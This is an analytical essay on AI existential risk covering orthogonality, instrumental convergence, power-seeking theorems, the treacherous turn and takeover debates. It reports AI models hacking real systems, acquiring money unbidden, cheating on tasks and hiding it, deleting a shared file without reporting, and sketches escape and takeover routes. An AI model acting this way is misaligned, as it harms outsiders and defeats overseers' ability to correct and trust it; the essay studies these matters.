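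MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019. With returns near one and AI doing all the research labour, Cotra's assumption makes *f* about one half. Feedback would then roughly double the pace of software progress, and the growth of chip supply would determine the pace from there. The doubling is probably close to METR's figure only by coincidence, because METR measured overall progress and people still do part of the work. But the calculation shows that a feedback loop can produce the kind of acceleration METR found without an explosion.

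None of this sets a firm limit on progress. The value of *f* rises if researchers learn to get the same information from smaller experiments, because labour then matters more and chips matter less, and it falls if experiments are a strict bottleneck. The strongest evidence for an explosion would be progress that kept accelerating for several years while a company's chip supply grew no faster than before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, but that acceleration has so far lasted about one year.

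## Would a superintelligent machine have goals that harm people?

A very capable machine endangers people only if something it pursues conflicts with what they need. Bostrom thought this was a serious possibility because high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and most goals would give a machine reasons to gain power. His claim about goals holds up well against its critics, but it shows only that a harmful superintelligence is possible. His claim about power is less secure, because a machine could have a reason to gain some power without having a reason to take over the world. The AI systems of 2026 sometimes break rules and cause harm to finish a task, but investigators have not found that these systems have a lasting aim of their own to harm people.

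### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph. If one axis represents intelligence and the other represents goals, almost every point represents a possible agent.

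Bostrom began by warning against picturing machines as people. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains, and their minds, though they seem very different, would be similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An artificial mind could differ from both far more than they differed from each other. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever.

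The thesis depends on a narrow meaning of intelligence, which Bostrom describes as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom can accept this, because the man could still be very good at planning.

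The main philosophical support comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything and keep the goals it started with. But Bostrom did not want to rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, a strong enough desire might override them, or a highly intelligent machine might never form them. Its workings might also be so alien that nothing in them corresponds to beliefs or desires. Bostrom even allows that there may be objective moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, but a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to understand them fully.

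Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, one of Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford, defends the thesis in *General purpose intelligence* but concedes that it is false if "taken literally". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

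Armstrong points out that to deny even this, a critic would have to believe that there is some goal for which no human society could ever build an efficient machine, even with huge resources, strong motivation and a million years to try. It is hard to believe that making paperclips is such a goal.

None of this makes a harmful goal likely. In a footnote, Bostrom explains that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence some particular goal might still be difficult in practice. Designers aim for a small part of the range of possible goals, much as people can type any string of letters but nearly always type in a language. Armstrong concludes that the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that they cannot count on intelligence to bring good goals.

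Bostrom made a separate claim about likelihood, that a simple goal such as calculating pi would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values. This was natural to think in 2012, when many people imagined a programmer writing the goal in code. Developers now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing and then reward the answers and actions they prefer. Nobody types in a final goal, so it is much less obvious which goals are easy to produce.

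### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that Bostrom's larger argument fails because of his narrow definition of intelligence. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

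A machine needs more of the general intelligence that people have to escape human control. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If the argument's premises use "intelligence" in these two different senses, its conclusion does not follow.

Müller and Cannon then check whether "intelligence" could have the same meaning in both premises. Suppose it means general intelligence. People can think about their own goals and change them, sometimes for moral reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing. A machine with far more general intelligence should be able to do the same, so the orthogonality thesis would need substantial new arguments.

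Both premises might instead concern instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo, a program that beats the best human players at the board game Go, already has superhuman instrumental intelligence of a kind. It threatens nobody, because it deals only with positions on a board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that secures computing power and electricity so that it can play better. Müller and Cannon reply that such a computer has stepped outside the game to consider its wider situation. They compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who decides which battles are worth fighting. They see no reason why a computer that can do this would not also examine its own goals.

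To show how odd this would be, they imagine a hugely improved AlphaGo. It can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently cannot think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Defenders can accept nearly all of this, because the orthogonality thesis does not limit what a machine can think. The improved AlphaGo might recognise that killing people is wrong and still try to win. A good con artist understands how much the victim will suffer and uses that understanding to do the job better. The thesis would be false only if such understanding had to change an agent's goals.

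Müller and Cannon doubt this reply. They ask whether anyone can have real moral insight without any motivation to act on it, and cite Immanuel Kant, who held that more rational beings would also be better motivated to act morally. They also ask whether a superintelligence without motivation could exist or endanger anyone. That question does not address the reply, since a machine that did not care about morality could still care about something else, such as Go. They also say that anyone who adopts the reply no longer needs the orthogonality thesis, but the reply supports the thesis, because if a generally intelligent agent can see what is right and not care, then general intelligence can be combined with bad goals.

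Philosophers have argued over Kant's view for more than two centuries without settling the question, and someone who sides with him has good reason to doubt the thesis. But to conclude that the machine would be safe, a Kantian must also assume that it would reach full moral understanding before it did any serious harm.

It is also unclear why reflection would lead the machine to change its goal. People usually give up a goal because it conflicts with something else they care about. A parent who works late every night, for example, might cut back for the sake of the children. A machine that cared only about winning at Go would have no such conflict. Müller and Cannon regard this as a form of relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, and complain that nobody states or defends it openly. But a defender of the argument can accept that some goals are better than others and still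 hold that a machine could have no interest in pursuing the better ones.

Müller and Cannon are right that people reflect on their goals and revise them, but intelligent people do not all end up with the same goals. Armstrong lists eminent scientists and mathematicians with very different characters, from the humanitarian Charles Darwin to the vindictive Isaac Newton, and adds Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who became a terrorist. Armstrong says the list is only a hint. He picked the examples himself, and the gap between Newton and an ordinary person is tiny compared with the gap between either of them and a superintelligence.

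So unless Kant was right, the orthogonality thesis still stands as a claim about what is possible, for general as well as instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon's point about stepping back also stands, and it matters more than their charge that the argument is invalid. A machine able to threaten humanity would have to understand people extremely well, including their moral views. The thesis leaves open whether that understanding would shape the machine's goals, which probably depends on how people train it. Müller and Cannon's two premises also omit the step explaining why a machine with an arbitrary goal would interfere with people at all.

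### Why a harmless goal could lead to harm

Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no hostility toward people, but it has a reason to stop them from turning it off, because then there would be fewer paperclips. It could also make more paperclips with more metal, energy and computing power, much of which people are using for other things. Bostrom adds in a footnote that human beings "certainly constitute physical resources" themselves.

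A machine with the goal of calculating pi would have the same reasons as one with the goal of making paperclips. This is called instrumental convergence, and it happens among people too. Few people want to file a tax return for its own sake, but most do, because trouble with the tax office would interfere with almost everything else they want.

Bostrom lists five such means and attaches exceptions to them.

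| Means | Why it helps with most goals | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | A program that can copy itself need not protect any one copy |
| Keeping the same final goals | A future self with different goals would not pursue the present ones | Others may trust the agent more if it changes its goals |
| Greater intelligence and knowledge | Better decisions make success more likely | Thinking has costs, and the agent may have good advisers |
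| Better technology | The same inputs produce more of what the agent wants | Development may cost more than it brings in |
| More resources | Matter and energy are useful for almost anything | Rivals may already hold them, or expansion may cost too much |

His example of an agent with no further use for intelligence is the sea squirt. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good, and then digests part of its own brain.

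Even a machine with a modest goal could keep acquiring resources indefinitely. Suppose its goal is to have exactly 32 paperclips, and after making them it calculates a 99.9 per cent chance that it counted correctly. It could raise that to 99.99 per cent by building more instruments and checking again, and could keep making smaller improvements after that. If using extra resources has no downside and the machine has no other goal, it never has a reason to stop. This assumes that the machine maximises its chance of success without limit; one that required only 99 per cent certainty would stop after making the paperclips.

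Bostrom's case is also strongest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He admits that a machine dealing with other powerful agents might have different reasons for acting, and he does not claim to understand them fully.

### From useful power to total power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power helps with many goals. He objects that people then slide from this to much stronger claims, and he separates three:

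- **Goal Realization:** some means, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

In his own definition, Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit directly from Goal Realization. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the rule of law. Anyone arguing that a machine would take over the world has to show that it would put almost no weight on what it destroyed in the process.

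This is a good objection to anyone who thinks the usefulness of power is enough to show that a superintelligence would harm people. A defender can answer that Thorstad doesn't rob banks only because he has other values, and that nobody has shown that a superintelligence would have them. The paperclip machine lacks them only because Bostrom described it that way. Whether real machines would resemble it depends on how they are trained.

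Training can go wrong. Thorstad describes a simulated agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers moved it to a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. But he thinks these failures are too small, and the systems too simple, to support predictions of catastrophe. A machine that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned by most definitions, but it wouldn't be a cause for concern.

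He also doubts that a superintelligence would so badly misunderstand its instructions. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagined one that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everybody tumours to run more medical trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best. Its reply was a refusal, on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives and not to cause needless harm.

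That counts against the old picture of a machine that plans brilliantly but takes requests far too literally. It is much weaker evidence about what a machine would do, since describing the right action is easier than taking it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) gives an example. One of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5, had described price-fixing as unethical, but then fixed prices in a business test and rationalised doing so. This looks like a small case of what Müller and Cannon doubted, an agent that can tell right from wrong but does not act accordingly.

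### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) replaced examples with a proof, using a standard mathematical model of choice called a Markov decision process. In this model, an agent moves between a finite number of situations, or states, by choosing actions. Each state has a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

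Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and cares only about its average reward in the long run. It will settle in the state with the highest reward. If we assign ten different rewards to the states at random, shutdown has a one in ten chance of getting the highest. The other nine times out of ten, the optimal policy is to avoid shutdown because another state has a higher reward, even though nobody gave the agent a wish to survive.

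The theorem generalises this. Suppose that one choice leaves open all the options that another does, apart from the names of the states, and possibly others. Under certain conditions on how the states are arranged, at least as many ways of assigning a given set of rewards to the states will favour the first choice as will favour the second. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" reward functions make it optimal to seek power.

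They define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible sets of rewards:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards, with later rewards counting for less. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent cannot change it. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher γ gives later rewards more weight. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

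If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average value of the only reward it offers. A state that lets the agent either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine such options in total, the power is 9/10.

Turner and colleagues also apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, ignoring the normal scoring, make it best for Pac-Man not to die immediately, because a dead Pac-Man can't reach any other state.

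The tendency to seek power appears in the model even though it contains no human drives. This answers a common objection from critics who suspected that people who fear power-seeking machines are projecting human drives onto them.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their result covers only optimal policies in finite settings, and that real trained policies are rarely optimal. They only conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they did not know when power-seeking would disempower anyone else. They also called it a simplification to count every shuffle of the rewards equally, because designers try to choose good rewards.

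Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result from optimal agents to "retargetable" ones in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). An agent is retargetable, roughly, if changing a setting, such as its goal, can redirect it towards a different outcome. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained systems tend to seek power "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". That condition may not hold. Reward strengthens whatever behaviour earned it, but the system need not end up aiming at reward, just as a dog that learned to sit for biscuits may sit for someone who has none.

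Thorstad's most effective criticism is an example he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it does nothing except count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem shows that most reward functions favour going there, so adding a Dreamland would be an easy way to remove the danger. Or perhaps a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

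For example, if we divide shutdown in the card game into 90 slightly different shutdowns and deal a card to each, while the other nine states still get one card each, the highest card goes to some form of shutdown in ten deals out of eleven. Changing only the description of the situation has turned an apparent wish to survive into an apparent wish to be turned off.

Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an actual agent by shuffling its rewards, because it acts on the rewards it has. The shuffled rewards are a worry only if training could easily have produced similar agents with those rewards. But engineers who train a warehouse robot, for example, do not assign rewards at random among the shelves and the off switch.

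Even an agent that resists shutdown may be far from wanting to rule the world. Under the theorem's definition, an agent that wants to save whales seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to save them. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose formal work also suggests that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. Gallow denies that this tendency gives them a reason to disempower people, because a world with fewer agents to interact with might offer fewer options. He adds that an agent with this tendency need not try to make its options as secure as possible.

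These criticisms show that we cannot predict how trained systems will behave from the theorem alone. The theorem is still useful to designers as a reminder that a machine that pursues a goal well will not necessarily let people turn it off, so someone has to train it to do so and check that the training worked.

### The treacherous turn

Observing a machine while it is weak may not reveal whether its goals are harmful. Bostrom gives the example of a machine that cares only about calculating the digits of pi. At first, its best plan may be to cooperate, since people give helpful machines more computing power and leave them switched on. If it later gains the opportunity to destroy humanity and expects to calculate more digits by doing so, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn", although its goal has not changed. In *Superintelligence* he called this the treacherous turn.

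If this is right, good behaviour is weak evidence of good goals. A friendly machine and a perfect deceiver would both pass every safety test, so someone who thought there was a 1 per cent chance that a machine was a perfect deceiver should still think so after it passes. Imperfect deceivers are easier to catch. One with an independent 5 per cent chance of giving itself away in each test has only about a 0.6 per cent chance of passing a hundred tests.

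Critics can fairly complain that the treacherous turn is difficult to refute, since a treacherous machine and a trustworthy one look the same until it is too late. The idea limits how much good behaviour can reassure anyone, but it is not evidence that any machine is treacherous. Perfect deceivers are also unlikely to appear without warning, because if training tends to produce hidden goals, earlier and clumsier systems should sometimes reveal them.

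Researchers can look for other signs, such as what a model writes while it reasons or what it admits when questioned. These methods are already unreliable. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Anthropic found that when Claude Mythos 5 was told that no outside observer would see its answer, it was more likely to admit that it might have done harm.

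### How AI systems misbehaved in 2026

Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic first described the cases it knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to their surroundings as simulated. After a longer investigation, it instead identified two faults in the models. The models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete the exercise.

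Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It released harmful software to the public, and 15 outside systems installed it. In the process, it looked for money to buy something it needed. Nobody had told it to acquire money, so this is a small real example of instrumental convergence. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

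Newer models did better but still not well. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Rates in ordinary use are probably much lower, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

In the four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. In the simulated runs, no model took severely harmful action while stating that both the systems and the people it was dealing with were real. This is almost the reverse of a treacherous turn, in which a machine behaves well in what it takes to be a test and badly in the real world. However, the comparison relies on the models' own statements, which Anthropic has become wary of trusting. Its study of Mythos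 5's internal activity gave weak signs that the model was sometimes less sure than it claimed.

A company has a stake in how it judges its own products, and METR agreed to investigate the incidents independently. The finding of no concealment also does not cover a separate British government evaluation. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online during that evaluation.

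Less dramatic rule-breaking is common. Every model that AISI checked for cheating in its hacking exercises cheated or tried to at least some of the time. AISI counts any action outside a task's rules or scope as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones, which AISI takes as a sign that training details matter a great deal.

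The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable public models, cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. At the other end of the range, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Faisal also describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

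Cheating rates vary widely even within one company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, which suggests that high intelligence does not by itself lead to cheating. It seems that developers can reduce cheating a lot, at least in tests like these.

They can also make it worse. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. In a simulated exercise that nobody could complete honestly, this version attacked an outside company in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the ordinary models tested did so. Thorstad is right that the older examples of misdirected training involved simple agents and minor failures, but in this case an advanced language model that had learned to cheat on tasks also became willing to attack a third party.

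Cheating also depends heavily on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents. After learning that the task would accept anything that passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among those who saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94 per cent cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Some of this may be learning, since a neighbour's cheat also shows an agent how to do it.

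This is good evidence that AI systems will sometimes pursue a task past its proper limits, even when doing so harms outsiders, but it does not strongly suggest a stable hostile goal. An agent with such a goal would keep working towards it from one task to the next, and would sometimes sacrifice the task it was given. Rates that vary from 2 to 44 per cent depending on a neighbour's example look more like a response to circumstances. But the paperclip machine was never hostile either. It differs from Claude Mythos 5 mainly because its goal never ends, whereas the runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

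## Could such a machine take control and end humanity?

A machine with harmful goals could do only as much harm as its circumstances allowed, so Bostrom's argument must show that a machine more intelligent than people would also be more powerful than all of them combined. Many critics think the argument fails here. They are right that intelligence alone cannot run a power station, and that a machine that depends on people has a strong reason to keep them alive. But a machine could depend on people and still rule them, and people could also lose control gradually without a machine seizing it. The AI models that outsiders have examined most closely probably could not have caused such a catastrophe in mid-2026, mainly because they were not capable enough.

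### A lead that nobody can close

Bostrom calls a lead big enough for "complete world domination" a decisive strategic advantage. A machine could have this advantage, or a company or government that controls such a machine could. If the holder uses it, the result may be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world in which one agency makes the most important decisions and can defeat any threat to its position.

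A singleton could be a democratic world government as well as a machine or a tyranny. Bostrom thinks a good singleton could end wars and arms races. But a bad one might last forever, because no outside power would remain to overthrow it, and that permanence would make it an existential catastrophe.

The faster AI improves, the more a head start matters. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival and both improve at the same rate. If ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, 67 million times. Bostrom concludes that in a takeoff lasting days or weeks, one project would probably finish before the next had begun. Over decades, several projects would probably advance together, since rivals would have time to hire away staff, steal secrets and copy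 ideas. He thinks a takeoff lasting months or years could produce either outcome. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is worrying but still far slower than a takeoff lasting days.

Bostrom considers the counterexample of the United States, which was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. He replies that American leaders had reasons for restraint that a machine might lack. They disagreed with one another, could not be sure of winning and cared about the harm another war would do. This is a fair reply, but it makes the argument depend even more on what the machine wants. The American arsenal was also small in those years, so the example may only show that a country can be far ahead in the most destructive technology of its time and still lack a decisive advantage.

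### What a machine would need besides intelligence

Bostrom's takeover story describes the treacherous turn in detail. While the machine is still hiding its plans, it hacks into computers, makes money and persuades people to help it. Once it acts openly, it might release nerve gas or tiny robots from hidden factories all over the world. Bostrom offers these weapons only as illustrations because, he argues, a superintelligence would think of something better. That is a reasonable point, but it leaves the most important physical step in the story without a mechanism that anyone can check.

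Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are more careful about this step, pointing out that doing very well on a cognitive task is not evidence of a complete route to extinction. A machine acting on its own would also need access to important systems, the ability to keep operating, and safeguards too weak to stop it. Each stage between the first failure and the final disaster requires its own argument.

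Some of these conditions are easier to meet than they sound, because people often provide them. Anthropic's models reached the real internet through a configuration mistake. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that in the separate British test that went wrong, the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. An AI agent without access to anything is safe but not very useful, so its owners have an ongoing reason to give it more.

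Killing everybody is much harder than breaking into a computer. People live all over the world in very different conditions, and some could adapt to almost any disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore separate extinction from two other permanent outcomes. In one, people survive but civilisation collapses and can never recover. In the other, people lose all meaningful influence over the future and have no realistic way of regaining it, though they may live in comfort. Evidence that a machine could take away people's influence in this way would not show that it could kill everyone, and showing that extinction is implausible does not rule out the other two outcomes.

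### Where could people intervene?

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023), by three academics and a Google vice-president, sets out what extinction by AI would require. They first reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. When plants spread rapidly in the Late Devonian, they changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill off three quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. One species can drive another to extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting it or ruining its environment, and the four writers argue that AI does none of these to people.

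AI doesn't compete with people for resources because people supply all its resources. To manage without people, it would need fully automated mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres and internet cables, and the supply chains that connect them. It cannot hunt people unless somebody gives it weapons. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people decide to build. Richards and colleagues call these checkpoints, because at each one people could see the danger growing and intervene. They add that a superintelligence would understand its dependence and try to preserve humanity, which it would need as people need oxygen-producing plants.

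The objection works well against one popular picture, in which a superintelligence kills everyone within hours of emerging, because the machine would stop running soon after the power stations did. However, the comparison with plants is less comforting than Richards and colleagues intend. People need plants but have still cleared many forests, and farmers depend on their cattle but still control them. A machine that needs human workers has a reason to keep enough of them alive and working, but no reason to leave them in charge.

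Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuild the argument as a list of five checkpoints:

1. People decide whether to build a superintelligence.
2. They decide whether to give up control of the resources it needs.
3. They decide whether to automate the whole economy.
4. They decide whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
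5. They can shut it down if it becomes a threat.

According to the argument, people can prevent the catastrophe if they can intervene at every checkpoint. Swoboda and colleagues think the last four checkpoints offer little protection, because they come after a superintelligence exists. It could earn money on financial markets, impersonate people, sway public opinion and break into military networks. It could also guard against a shutdown by storing copies of itself in many places, or by becoming so much a part of the power grid and the banks that switching it off would do enormous damage.

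Swoboda and colleagues are persuasive about shutdown but go too far when they infer from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence that the machine would probably find ways to acquire resources without human help. The definition concerns thinking, but making computer chips also requires a factory. Money from the markets would pay for one, but people would still have to build it, at least at first. They might not know whom they were working for, or they might know and work willingly. So the machine's dependence on people would probably delay a takeover and give people more chances to discover it, though they might still fail to.

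The one checkpoint before a superintelligence exists is more promising. Steven Pinker, a psychologist and prominent critic of AI doom, sees little reason to worry because, he wrote, the way to deal with an all-powerful malevolent computer is straightforward: "don't build one." MIRI recommends more or less the same policy but considers the situation an emergency. It holds that governments can still avert catastrophe if they respond forcefully enough.

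They differ partly over how much warning people would get. MIRI's researchers expect very little, because computers seldom stay at human level for long. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. If general intelligence improved as quickly, a machine might go from too weak to worry about to too strong to stop before people had agreed on what was happening. Go is a favourable case, though, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the result of each is immediately clear, whereas a machine learning to take over a country would get no such practice.

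In the book that brought MIRI's view to a wide public, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine how people could lose control of a machine. It copies itself out of its developer's reach, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease that leaves the survivors dependent on AI for treatment and labour. This order of events is a direct answer to Richards and colleagues, because the machine keeps people alive until it can replace them. Each step is imaginable, but the machine takes over only if every step succeeds and people respond badly throughout.

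### Would anyone notice?

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that if computers were trying to exterminate humanity, people would notice and turn them off. Swoboda and colleagues point out that by 2023 he was warning of existential risk from AI, though chiefly from people who misuse it.

One of the four Claude break-ins took place in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 records of model activity and found three incidents, but missed the fourth because the search overlooked some of the records. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious.

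So people did notice, but in one case it took them about seven months and they needed AI's help. The model had not tried to hide, and a system that did would be harder to catch, although investigators who knew what to look for might be quicker the second time.

Noticing an incident is also easier than recognising that the next model is too dangerous to build. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to seize control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Setting a point at which to reconsider development is of limited use if the people involved cannot agree on whether they have reached it.

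Swoboda and colleagues also doubted that AI companies would cooperate. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, called for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems, and no leading laboratory joined. This evidence now looks dated. Cotra reports that after the incidents of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed part of their training to improve safety. Companies will therefore sometimes slow down when something alarming happens. But these slowdowns were voluntary, so the companies could end them, and a warning that persuades one company may not persuade its competitors.

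### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anything like a sudden takeover is possible, because powerful technologies take a long time to change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and accept that its effects may be just as large. But they expect the change to take decades, because someone has to turn a new method into a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work.

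Factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric motors gained little until they had redesigned their factories around electricity, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

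Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people thousands of years ago, but far more power, because they have better tools and institutions. AI is one of those tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to use it to increase their own power while keeping AI under control. Owners can limit a system's access, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, as they already do with other dangerous machinery. But if tools and institutions give a mind its power, a machine doesn't have to spend thousands of years inventing them, because it can use the ones that already exist.

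Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody would put the paperclip machine in charge of a factory until it had proved itself on smaller jobs. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would soon turn it off and redesign it.

The record of 2026 only partly fits this sensible account of how companies ought to behave. Anthropic changed its security and training in response to its models' misbehaviour. However, the models had broken into real systems during a test, which is where Narayanan and Kapoor expect owners to catch such faults safely. Companies also do not always withdraw a model that breaks rules. Google offers Gemini 3.8 Flash to customers, although the model cheated in most of Gray Swan's test runs.

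Other critics dispute the inference that AI will be safe because its effects will be slow. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI the same kind of technology as earlier inventions. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes the claims that adoption will be slow and that people can control a system without getting its goals right.

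Slow adoption in hospitals is also weak evidence about AI companies, where a dangerous system would first appear. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model exists, without waiting for a regulator or retraining a workforce. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models as unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about slow adoption across the economy as a whole and still be wrong about the few AI companies that matter most for Bostrom's argument.

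Their view is hard to test against the latest model. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, advised readers not to adopt it merely because OpenAI's new model, GPT-5, had disappointed them. By the same reasoning, an impressive new model doesn't refute it. The view would be in doubt if organisations began giving AI systems control over dangerous equipment within months of each advance.

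### Mueller's three fallacies

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025) that the idea of a machine taking over rests on three mistakes. The first is the belief that machines can have "general" intelligence. The second is the habit of giving them human desires such as self-preservation. The third is the assumption that superior intelligence would give a machine unlimited power over physical resources and social institutions.

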